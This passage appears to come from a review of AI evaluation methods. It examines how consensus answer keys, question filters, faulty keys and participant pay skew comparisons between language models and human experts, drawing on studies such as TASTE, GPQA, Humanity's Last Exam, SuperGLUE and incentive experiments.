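In practice the models fell far short of this. McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, collected 750 such questions and compared ten models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. Models often matched the students but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, treating new information as more decisive than the panel did.

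So a consensus key doesn't automatically favour models, even when the scoring rule rewards conformity. It is less clear that the models' medical judgement was worse. Among the people, scores rose with seniority, which suggests that the key measures something doctors learn. That could be good judgement or a professional habit of caution. A doctor who correctly saw that a finding was decisive would lose marks for disagreeing with a hesitant panel.

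### Models and a combined expert answer

Experts who answer in their own words can give different answers that are all correct. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a study at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, where researchers hope to use AI to sift the evidence on which microbes cause cancer. Seven specialists from the university used a questionnaire to assess 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people, with three specialists reading each paper. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed the same questionnaire.

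The researchers first measured how well the three experts agreed with one another. They then added a model as a fourth member and checked whether agreement fell. Across all question types, adding either GPT model made no significant difference, while adding either Gemini model lowered agreement. On the multiple-choice questions, adding a GPT model raised agreement because the GPT models' answers tended to match the majority's.

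It is fairly easy to agree with a panel like this one. The study describes the experts as agreeing strongly, since at least two of the three gave the same answer in 92% of multiple-choice cases. But if three people choose at random among four options, at least two will match 62.5% of the time, and on a yes/no question at least two always will. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers set it aside because one differing answer has a large effect when there are only three or four raters. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact figure, but it doesn't show that the experts agreed strongly.

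For 75 free-text answers, the researchers also merged the three experts' responses into a reference answer. All four models overlapped more with the merged answer than with individual experts' answers. The researchers think the models were combining insights from several specialities, and found no sign that any model consistently resembled a particular expert.

There are more mundane explanations. The judge, GPT-5, used one rubric to compare pairs of answers and another to compare the models' answers with the merged answer, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. The models also wrote much more than the experts, often listing many observations where an expert gave one or two, and a longer list will usually cover more of a merged answer.

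The bigger problem is that nobody scored the experts against the merged answer. Suppose three experts each make two good points, with no overlap. Each expert covers only a third of the merged six-point answer, and none of it if their own points are removed. A model that lists four of the six points would look far more complete than any of the experts. It might be, but the study can't show this without giving the experts the same test and a similar instruction about length.

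The researchers' close reading of the free-text answers reveals more than the scores do. In 62 of the 75 answers, GPT-5 added information that the experts had left out, and the original paper supported it every time. GPT-5 gets no credit for this under a key made from the experts' answers. In one case, all three experts thought that a paper helped to meet a criterion for causing cancer, and GPT-5 disagreed. The researchers considered its stricter reading valid, but it still counts as a departure from expert opinion in the agreement measure.

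The Gemini models' disagreements with the experts were much less impressive. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, yet the two Gemini models scored it as meeting eight and ten of the ten criteria, including some that require experiments. The experts were right in this case, and the fall in agreement reflected a real fault in the models.

A model that agrees with experts may not have done the checking that their ratings are supposed to reflect. GPT-5 gave the papers ratings close to the experts', but when it read the papers in full, it found only one of the 13 contradictions that a trainee clinician-scientist had found. It found 12 of them when given just the relevant passages. It also found five that the trainee had missed and reported two that weren't really there. Most of the contradictions were minor.

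### When models match experts less often than people do

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The people and models in *TASTE* only judge written plans, whereas those in *TasteVal* work on research tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher was strongly confident in their judgements of both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Baig and colleagues then limited how often any proposal could appear,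 which left 92 pairs.

So the key consists of individual opinions, each revised after a conversation with one colleague. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. These scores matched the key 77% of the time. The models matched it about 41% to 60% of the time, and random guessing would average 50%.

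Even the top score, by Claude Fable 5, may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random, the best would have got at least 55 of the 92 pairs right about half the time. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it was allowed more reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it had to score proposals one at a time. The other 18 models all scored within two standard deviations of chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

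The human score of 77% is also less reliable than it looks. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues emphasise that the labels became usable only after discussion and filtering for strong confidence. Together, these two steps raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further.

This is a sensible way to find pairs with a clear answer, but it favors people over models because it selects the pairs on which people are most likely to agree. The human score also depends on small decisions. Removing surplus pairs at random, rather than by the rule Baig and colleagues used, gives human scores between 70% and 82%. They also left out seven pairs on which the other researchers' scores tied, though the models had to answer those. Counting ties as half right would lower the human score to about 75%.

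Some of the agreement among researchers reflects knowledge. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work, and a conversation can correct both. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. When two people settle a disagreement of this kind, one may only have adopted the other's taste.

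Independent taste is an unlikely explanation for the models' low scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the prompt, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding the prompt improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt.

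Some of the gap, however, came from not knowing what this group of researchers wanted. Fable 5 scored 46% without their rubric and 60% with it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59% with the rubric and 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' preferences. Baig and colleagues noticed that models given examples often relied on crude rules about, for instance, which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can score higher this way without getting better at judging research.

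A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and Fable 5 were too constrained. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently could not search the web. The objection seems right, and it makes 77% a poor estimate of what researchers could do with a day to think.

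*TastyBench*, an earlier test of research judgement, uses the speed at which papers gain citations instead of expert opinion. Models did badly there too, which is some evidence that their poor results on *TASTE* don't just reflect disagreement with one small panel. But citations partly measure popularity, so carrying out some of the proposals in *TASTE* would be a better check. That would be expensive, since researchers judged them as four-month projects for two people.

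Tutoring transcripts provide a clearer case of models losing marks because they don't know a panel's conventions. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, asked six models to label what tutors were doing in 4,032 utterances from mathematics lessons, using a set of 30 labels that included "none". The answer key came from two veteran mathematics teachers with doctorates, who labelled the utterances separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

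The models worked from a codebook, a written guide to what each label means. Their pooled answers matched the key 53.4% of the time with the experts' first version of the codebook and 57.8% with the version the experts finished six months later. Both figures are averages over the eight ways He and colleagues pooled the answers, which included a majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method.

The same six models did best with a third version of the codebook, matching the key 64.9% of the time. For this version, each expert spent a little under three hours labelling 60 utterances on which the models had disagreed, and explained each choice. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then used these explanations to rewrite the first codebook. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote it without help from the experts, the score stayed at 53.1%.

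The rewrite removed about a quarter of the original mismatches without adding to the six models' knowledge of teaching, because it gave them better instructions on how these two experts distinguished similar labels. The key also had flaws. The experts had accepted more than one label for 6.1% of the utterances, but the scoring counted only the first. The experts also did not update agreed labels when they later revised the codebook.

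He and colleagues don't report a score for any other expert, so their results don't show that models are worse than experts at labelling tutoring. A third mathematics teacher with only the first codebook might also have matched about half of the labels. The 53.4% could mean that the models understood little about tutoring, or that the two experts had developed labelling conventions that an outsider wouldn't know.

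### Predicting what happened in class

Scoring against real outcomes should avoid the problem of conformity. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,492 accounts of difficult classroom situations in Czech schools. Each describes a pupil's behaviour, the teacher's response and the outcome. Five education experts and six language models judged 310 of these cases without seeing the outcome. The experts matched the recorded outcome 57% to 64% of the time and the models 46% to 58%.

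These outcomes come from 241 trainee teachers, who described how they thought their own interventions had turned out, mainly to get feedback in group sessions after their teaching practice. Two education experts then sorted the descriptions into failure, short-term or partial success, and long-term success. No independent observer watched the pupils, and a trainee on a temporary placement may leave before seeing whether a success lasts. The answer key is therefore closer to a measure of what happened than a panel's vote is, but it still depends on one trainee's opinion and two experts' interpretation of it.

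The models and the experts also did different tasks. The models chose one of the three outcomes or answered "don't know". The experts rated how appropriate each intervention was, from −2 to +2, and the researchers converted −2 into a prediction of failure, −1 and 0 into short-term success, and +1 and +2 into long-term success. An expert could think an intervention unwise and still expect it to work, but the ratings couldn't record that.

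The published error tables make the experts' lead look even less secure:

| Recorded outcome | Approximate number of cases | Experts correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 12 | 32% | 46% |
| Short-term success | 103 | 29% | 55% |
| Long-term success | 185 | 72% | 50% |
| Average of the three rows | | 44% | 50% |

The case counts were chosen to match the best model's error rates and its overall accuracy of 58%. They imply that about 62% of the scored cases were long-term successes. The paper reports 45%, but at that share the best model's accuracy would have been only about 54%.

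If the 62% figure is right, someone who predicted long-term success every time would have beaten every model and come within about two points of the best expert's reported score. The experts gained from choosing that answer more often than the models did, in about 63% of cases compared with about 42%. If each type of outcome counts equally, the average model does better than the average expert, though a third of that result depends on only 12 failures.

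The study also tested only open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, partly because the researchers wanted systems that schools could run without sending out sensitive data. That is a good reason, but the choice limits what the study can show about the best AI. Overall, *Edustories* is poor evidence that education experts predict classroom outcomes better than models do.

It is much better evidence that consensus and outcomes can differ. The five experts' labels agreed with each other in 83% of cases, far more often than they agreed with the recorded outcomes. If experts with the error rates in the table made their mistakes independently, two of them would agree only about half the time. They evidently shared ideas about which interventions were good, and those ideas often didn't match what the trainees said had happened. If the experts' majority opinion had been the answer key,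 each expert would probably have scored more than 80%, and a reader could easily have taken this as a sign of skill.

### What decides the direction of the bias

A consensus key is most likely to favour models when the panel's views are widely available in writing and the people in the comparison are from outside the panel's field, as with emotional intelligence tests. Combining several experts' answers also favours models unless the study controls for length, because models write more.

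The answer key is likely to lower models' scores unfairly when the panel follows unwritten conventions, as in the tutoring study, or was chosen for agreement on matters of taste, as in *TASTE*. A model can also lose marks for being right about something the panel missed, and the microbiology study has plausible examples. But a low score isn't evidence that a model knew better than the panel, since the models in these studies also made many ordinary mistakes.

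Choosing a consensus key over an outcome-based key makes little difference to whether models or experts score higher if the panel is nearly always right, or if models and experts outside the panel share its mistakes equally often. It is hard to say how common this is, because none of these studies reports scores for the same models and experts under both keys.

That missing experiment would be easy to analyse. Suppose a panel's majority is wrong on a share w of the questions in a two-choice test, and on those questions fresh experts are right with frequency e and the model with frequency m. The consensus key reverses the marks on those questions only, so the model's true lead of m − e on them becomes e − m. Switching from the outcome-based key to the consensus key therefore changes the model's overall lead by

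2w(e − m).

If the panel is wrong on 20% of questions, and fresh experts get 30% of those questions right while the model gets 10%, the consensus key adds eight points to the model's lead. If the model gets 50% of them right instead, the key reduces its lead by eight points. Only the questions the panel gets wrong affect the result, and a 300-question test would have about 60 of them. The experiment therefore needs either a long test or a subject in which experts are often mistaken.

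*SoundnessBench*, by Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a set of 1,099 research proposals labelled according to reviewers' opinions. For 327 of them, they also collected judgements from experts who saw only the proposal. Comparing the two sets of labels could show how much a score depends on the choice of panel, but both sets are opinions.

*Edustories* has more of the necessary data because it includes several experts' judgements and a recorded outcome for the same cases. Researchers could sort the outcomes into long-term success and everything else, use three of the experts as the panel and the other two as fresh experts, and add current models. They would also need better outcome data, ideally from someone other than the trainee, who would check on the pupil some months later.

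## Audits of published human baselines and their answer keys

Researchers seldom repeat another team's human baseline, but several have audited published ones to check who took the test, what they earned and whether the answer key was right. The older audits cover language tests and crowdworkers, and the newer ones cover exam questions so hard that few people can check them.

### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

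By the early 2020s, models had passed the human scores on many popular language tests, and some researchers called the results superhuman. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked into where two of those human scores came from. SuperGLUE is a collection of ten tasks in language understanding, and SQuAD asks for the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. The best systems beat people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks. Five of the ten show how much the human baselines varied:

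| SuperGLUE task | Share of test items people answered | How the score combines people | Hourly pay | Best system's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 3% | majority of five | $23.75 | 3.4 points |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 17% | majority of five | $17 | 2.4 points |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 21% | average of individuals | none given | −2.3 points |
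| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | 100% | majority of four | none given | 7.8 points |
| ReCoRD (reading with common sense) | 100% | not stated | $3.60 | 4.7 points |

The small samples are probably a less serious problem than the pay, though Declerck and colleagues call them the most glaring one. A small random sample makes a human score noisier but doesn't bias it up or down. The noise still matters when results are close. The human score of 89% on BoolQ comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of about three points, so the best system's lead there could easily be luck.

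Low pay, by contrast, can be expected only to lower human scores. The audit suggests that pay of $3.60 an hour may help explain the large gap on ReCoRD. That's plausible, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this table to show it, and experiments that vary pay are better evidence. The $23.75 figure is also approximate, since *SuperGLUE* (2019) took it from TurkerView. *SuperGLUE* also used only workers who had scored at or above the median in training, which would have raised the human score.

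The first version of SQuAD asked workers to answer five questions in two minutes, for $9 an hour. Its creators took one person's answer to each question as the human answer and marked it against the other people's. A worker who highlighted "the river Rhine" when the others highlighted "Rhine" got no credit for an exact match. A model trained on thousands of these answers can learn how much text people usually highlight. The best system beat the human score by 8.3 points on exact matches. The second version allowed a minute per question and took a majority vote for the human answer. The best system's lead was then 4.1 points, although the questions had changed too.

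Some of the answer keys contained clear errors. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the answer marked correct is that washing your hair with it is bad. In a MultiRC question, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. Declerck and colleagues found these errors by reading through tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. A few of their objections are debatable. They see no evidence in one passage that a redback spider's bite can kill, but the passage notes that nobody has died from one since an antivenom appeared in 1956, which suggests that people did before.

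Faulty keys like these can favour trained models over people, because the training examples often contain the same faults. In one SuperGLUE task, the key usually treats sentences like "I don't think they should abolish it" as meaning "they should not abolish it". A model can learn this pattern from the training data, while a careful reader may decide that the speaker hasn't quite said that and lose the mark.

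WiC's creators assumed that dictionary examples would separate a word's meanings clearly. Declerck and colleagues tested this by giving six WiC items to 25 people at a Danish language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022. Most participants disagreed with the key on three of the six. On one, 17 of the 24 who answered thought that "fall" means different things in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the key marks the meanings as the same. Across all six items, 52% of the votes matched the key, compared with 80% in the published human baseline. However, the three disputed items also appear in the audit's list of problem cases, so the six are unlikely to be typical of WiC.

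*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) had already tried to measure how much unclear items lower human scores. Five crowdworkers answered each of up to 500 items per task from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, and their majority vote was taken as the human answer. People scored 87.1 on average and BERT, a leading model of the time, scored 80.5. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5. The human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2 in the paper's table, an increase of 3.6 points, although the paper's text gives 3.1.

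Nangia and Bowman took this as evidence that vague instructions had lowered human scores. But keeping only unanimous items favors the people who voted, even if every instruction is clear. In the earlier example of five experts who are each right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right on 83.7% of all questions but on 98.6% of the unanimous ones. A model that is also right 83.7% of the time, with errors independent of the experts' errors, would tie with the panel on the whole test but trail it by 15 points on the unanimous questions.

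A different experiment in the same paper supports their explanation better. The task was to spot duplicate questions from the website Quora. BERT, trained on 364,000 examples, had an F1 score of 72.1, while crowdworkers who had seen 20 examples scored 59.5. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 55.8, below the workers'. Much of BERT's original lead evidently came from learning this particular data set's criteria for duplicates.

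### GPQA and its accuracy ceiling

GPQA paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average, about four times the best rate on SuperGLUE. It has 448 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answer. In a post for NYU, first author David Rein gave a rough breakdown of the work. A writer spent 30 minutes on each question, two other experts in the field spent 15 minutes each trying to answer it, and three experts from other fields spent 20 minutes each. That is two hours of paid time per question, and the whole set cost about $120,000.

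People from other fields spent over 35 minutes per question on average, partly because of large bonuses for correct answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that they still got only 34% right. Experts in each field, whom Rein calls expert validators, got 65%. If the experts really had only about 15 minutes per question, they might have done better with more time.

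The 74% accuracy often cited for GPQA's experts is an adjusted figure. Validators chose a different answer from the question writer's in 35% of cases, which gives a measured accuracy of 65%. Rein and colleagues reviewed those disagreements and found that in a quarter of them the validator admitted or described making a mistake. Counting that quarter as correct raises the figure to 74%. *Sanity Checks* describes the adjustment as discounting questions that the experts found to be flawed, but in Rein's account the mistakes were in the experts' own answers.

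The 74% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of questions that have an answer experts accept. It is too high as an expert baseline, because validators get credit for realising afterwards that they were wrong and models don't. The 65% figure is the fairer comparison, but only on the full set of questions that the validators answered.

Rein uses the 74% as an accuracy ceiling. Up to 26% of the questions may contain mistakes, so a model that scores above 74% on the full set is probably matching some faulty answers. Further gains would increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes. Rein thinks this is a useful skill, but it is different from knowing chemistry.

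Someone can get the "right" answer to a bad question, as happened with a physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how a quantum system changes. The question wrongly attributed the operators to a state of the system instead of to the change, and it contained an error in a formula. One validator noticed the wording, but the other agreed with the writer and said they liked the question a lot. A physicist who later contacted Rein had used general conditions that any correct answer must meet to work out which option the writer intended.

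The ceiling is an estimate, and it may be too low. Some validators probably made mistakes without admitting them, in which case fewer than 26% of the questions are faulty. Rein also assumes that models learn to answer the good questions before they start matching the answer key on the faulty ones. Passing the ceiling is a warning sign, but a model that scores 70%, below the ceiling, could already have gained some of its marks from misconceptions it shares with the question writers, as in the invented test with misconceptions.

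### Keeping only what the validators got right

Evaluators mostly use GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it makes the validators' results useless as a baseline on the remaining questions.

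Suppose two expert validators answer 1,000 questions. Each has a 90% chance of answering each of the 500 easier questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the 500 harder ones, for an average of 65%. The organisers keep only the questions that both validators answer correctly, which leaves 0.9² × 500 = 405 easier questions and 0.4² × 500 = 80 harder ones, a total of 485. Both validators score 100% on those 485 because the organisers removed every question that either of them got wrong.

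A fresh expert of the same ability would not score 100%. That expert would get about 0.9 × 405 + 0.4 × 80 = 396 of the 485 right, or 82%. Now add a model that answers 70% of both kinds correctly:

| Test-taker | All 1,000 questions | The 485 kept |
|---|---|---|
| The two validators | 65% | 100% |
| A fresh expert | 65% | 82% |
| The model | 70% | 70% |

The model's 70% on the kept questions is 12 points below what a fresh expert would score on them. An evaluator who compares it with the validators' 100% on those questions would conclude that the model is 30 points worse than experts, while one who compares it with the 65% from the full set would conclude that it is five points better. Neither could calculate the true gap from the validators' scores without knowing how the questions varied in difficulty. GPQA Diamond's extra rule about non-experts probably removes some of the easiest questions,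 so fresh experts would gain less there than in this example. Measuring how much they would gain requires testing people who had no part in the selection.

The filter also changes the accuracy ceiling. Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are sound, and guesses that the true share is near the top of that range. The share depends on why validators agree with a faulty key. Suppose 26% of the original questions have wrong answers in the key. If validators match those answers only by guessing among four options, both will do so one time in 16, and about 3% of the questions left after the filter will be faulty. If each validator instead shares the writer's mistake half the time, about 15% will be. Both figures assume that validators match the key 65% of the time overall and that their errors are otherwise independent. A ceiling of 97% leaves much more room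 to compare strong models than one of 85%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) addressed the same question without experts. It ranks benchmark items by how strongly the pattern of models' answers suggests that the key is wrong, and flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions. On these, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same option, which the key marks as wrong. Either a wrong key or a well-designed trap would produce this pattern. The audit treated all six keys as correct because non-experts could not reliably judge them, so specialists would still need to review the questions. The method also can't detect mistakes that the strong models share with the question writers.

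### Dropping questions that models solve

Many newer benchmarks apply the opposite filter and reject questions that current models can answer. Suppose a model and an expert each solve 60% of a set of questions, independently of each other. If the organisers remove every question the model solved, the model scores zero on the rest and the expert still scores 60%. The 60-point gap comes entirely from the filter. Models similar to the one used for filtering will also lose points, and later models that work differently will lose fewer.

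Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known test of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). A short-answer question was accepted only if every model in the check got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. The organisers acknowledge that low scores are partly by design, but still present them as a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier". That frontier consists of contributors' answers to their own questions, not the scores of experts who sat the exam.

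This filter also raises the share of wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly fails a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 submissions have wrong keys. If models solve 85% of the sound questions but match only 5% of the wrong keys, 1,425 sound questions and 475 with wrong keys survive. A quarter of the 1,900 remaining keys are then wrong, up from 5% before the filter. The 19% pass rate in this example is close to HLE's, where about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts reached human review. The reviewers then had to catch the bad questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

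A more lenient filter reduces the problem. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematical questions, accepted a question if no more than three of five models solved it. Contributors saw the models' replies and often corrected their questions or answers as a result. The original authors also reviewed every question that no model had solved, the group most likely to contain wrong keys.

Checking only those questions creates a bias of its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models handle statistics exams, reviewed the key whenever no more than one model agreed with it. The study found and corrected two wrong answers in the key for the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Such corrections can raise the models' scores but will hardly ever lower them, because the review skips any wrong answer in the key that most models also gave. If people have taken the same exam,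 a fair review would also cover questions that models get right and people get wrong.

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Stanford researchers use a broader set of statistical signals to decide which questions to review. They look for questions with unusual patterns of success and failure across models, have a language model screen them, and pass the rest to human reviewers. They found faults that an earlier clean-up of two mathematics tests had missed, including answer keys that treated percentage growth as a fixed yearly amount. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), 84% of the questions the method flagged across nine benchmarks had real flaws. That figure covers only flagged questions, so it doesn't measure how many faulty ones the method missed. In one comparison, corrections moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place.

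Some of those flaws were in the marking software rather than the answer key. One program rejected "$5.00" because the key had "$5". Such errors can distort a comparison if people and models format their answers differently.

### Checks of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has had more outside scrutiny than most tests. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*; The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The HLE organisers ran their own audits before and after that. The largest check, *HLE-Verified* by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba, covered the entire exam.

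| Audit | Questions checked | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE organisers, before release | two samples of 200 | students from top US universities, then organisers and question authors | 15.4% disputed |
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | an AI research agent and independent experts | about 29% of answers contradicted by published research |
| HLE organisers, in response | a subset in biology, chemistry and health | several reviewers, with a reply from the author | about 18% disputed |
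| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 | outside experts, AI models and in-house experts | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 unresolved |

The difference between 29% and 18% is largely due to how many experts must object before a question counts as disputed. The organisers report that their own figure rises from 18% to 25% if one objection is enough. They argue against that rule because, in several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had overlooked.

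This is a good argument, and FutureHouse's standard is also weak because published papers can be wrong or contradict one another. Ríos notes that about 20% of the answers fell into a middle category that depended on interpretation. But letting question writers defend their own questions probably makes the organisers' figure too low, because they had a personal stake in them, including prizes of $5,000 for the top 50 and $500 for the next 500.

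The organisers also say in their defence that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily confirm from the literature. If so, other specialists in the same field would also have trouble answering those questions. A group of experts could therefore set a low human baseline on HLE even if they knew everything their field had published.

The figures from Zhai and colleagues look far worse, with only 27% of the exam passing unchanged, but many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which is not used in scoring. The reviewers lacked the expertise to decide many of the 689 unresolved questions, especially in physics, engineering and the humanities.

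Their model results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on text-only questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and about ten points on the whole text-only exam. If the entire gain came from the changed questions, those questions must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the six other models gives between about 24% and 29%. These estimates are close to FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' one-dissenter figure of 25%, although they include questions with faulty wording as well as wrong answers.

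All seven models also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole. Many of these questions may have been fairly easy and passed HLE's difficulty filter only because of their faults. But the corrections may also be biased towards the answers that models give, because Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair faulty questions.

At least one correction is open to argument. A computer science question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the hardware carries out the two models' calculations differently and rounding varies. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched the real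 system might well defend the original answer.

The error rate now matters a great deal because models have improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. If about a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score about 75%, so Fable 5.2 has almost no room to improve. Some of its marks would also probably come from matching wrong keys, which it had either predicted or found online. If the organisers' figure of 15.4% is right, a model that knew every true answer would score about 85%, and another ten points could still be real progress.

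The organisers had planned for this with HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating as models reached the noise ceiling. They have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and lists the original HLE and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A cleaner answer key should raise the ceiling, but how to interpret a score on HLE-Diamond depends on how the organisers chose the questions. Keeping those on which strong models agree with the key would inflate the models' scores, just as GPQA Diamond's filter inflates its validators' scores.

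## Experiments on pay and effort in test-takers

Participants in the audited baselines earned between $3.60 an hour, on one SuperGLUE task, and almost $100 an hour, on GPQA. Measuring how much pay matters requires an experiment in which similar people take the same test for different amounts. Economists and psychologists have run many such experiments, though the best-known ones tested students, school pupils and online volunteers rather than experts.

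### When money raises scores

*The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that paid people nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. The most common result was no effect on average performance. Pay helped mostly on tasks where attention and persistence improve the answer, such as memorising, clerical work and simple predictions. Starting to pay for performance made a difference more often than raising that pay did.

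In one study, Libby and Lipe showed participants a list of 28 checks that accountants might look for when auditing a firm. Some participants received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each check they remembered, and the top five got another $5 each. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-pay group. But when participants only had to pick out the checks they had seen from a longer list, the second group and the flat-pay group scored 16.3 and 15.8, respectively. If expert tests work the same way, poor pay would lower scores more on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. One memory experiment is limited evidence for this, but it fits the broader pattern.

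Trying harder can also make people less accurate. In another of the studies, participants used students' grades to predict who had won honours, and they had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right.

Even when pay doesn't change the average score, it often narrows the spread, because fewer people do extremely badly. Poor motivation can therefore distort an expert baseline more if it uses the mean than if it uses the median or the best individual's score.

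Camerer and Hogarth included studies they happened to know of and counted results instead of pooling them, so they could have missed small effects. They also describe a more systematic review of 47 studies, in which pay usually increased how much work people did. Only six of those studies measured the quality of the work, which is what benchmark scores mostly measure, and pay had only weak effects on it.

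### Paying too little

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university entrance test. Every student received 60 shekels (about $17) for turning up. One group got nothing more, and the other three earned 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The experiment, published in 2000, became well known because the students on the smallest bonus did worst.

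| Bonus per correct answer | Mean score out of 50 | Median | Students below 16 | Mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 31 | 6 of 40 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 cents) | 23.1 | 25 | 11 of 40 | 30.7 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 35.5 | none | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 37 | none | 34.1 |

The best-known result, that people offered the smallest bonus did worse than those offered none, is also the least certain. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the bonus had no effect. A second experiment, in which pairs of teenagers collected money for charity, found a similar pattern, but the statistical evidence is no stronger. Pairs who got no commission collected an average of 239 shekels, those on a 1% commission 154 and those on 10% 219.

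For an expert baseline, the more useful comparison is between the first and third rows, because the "unpaid" students received a flat fee. Adding one shekel per correct answer raised the mean by 6.3 questions, or nearly 13 percentage points, and reduced the standard deviation from about 14 questions to about 9. Most of the difference in means came from six of the 40 students on the flat fee, who scored below 16. Four of them scored zero, while everyone on the two larger bonuses scored at least 16. Without those six, the difference shrinks from 6.3 questions to 1.6. An evaluator who noticed and replaced the people who weren't trying would have recovered most of the gain without the bonus, though people who try a little are harder to notice.

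Tripling the bonus from one shekel to three had no measurable effect. Differences between people mattered much more. According to a comment on Decision Science News, students offered the same high bonus differed by as many as 34 questions.

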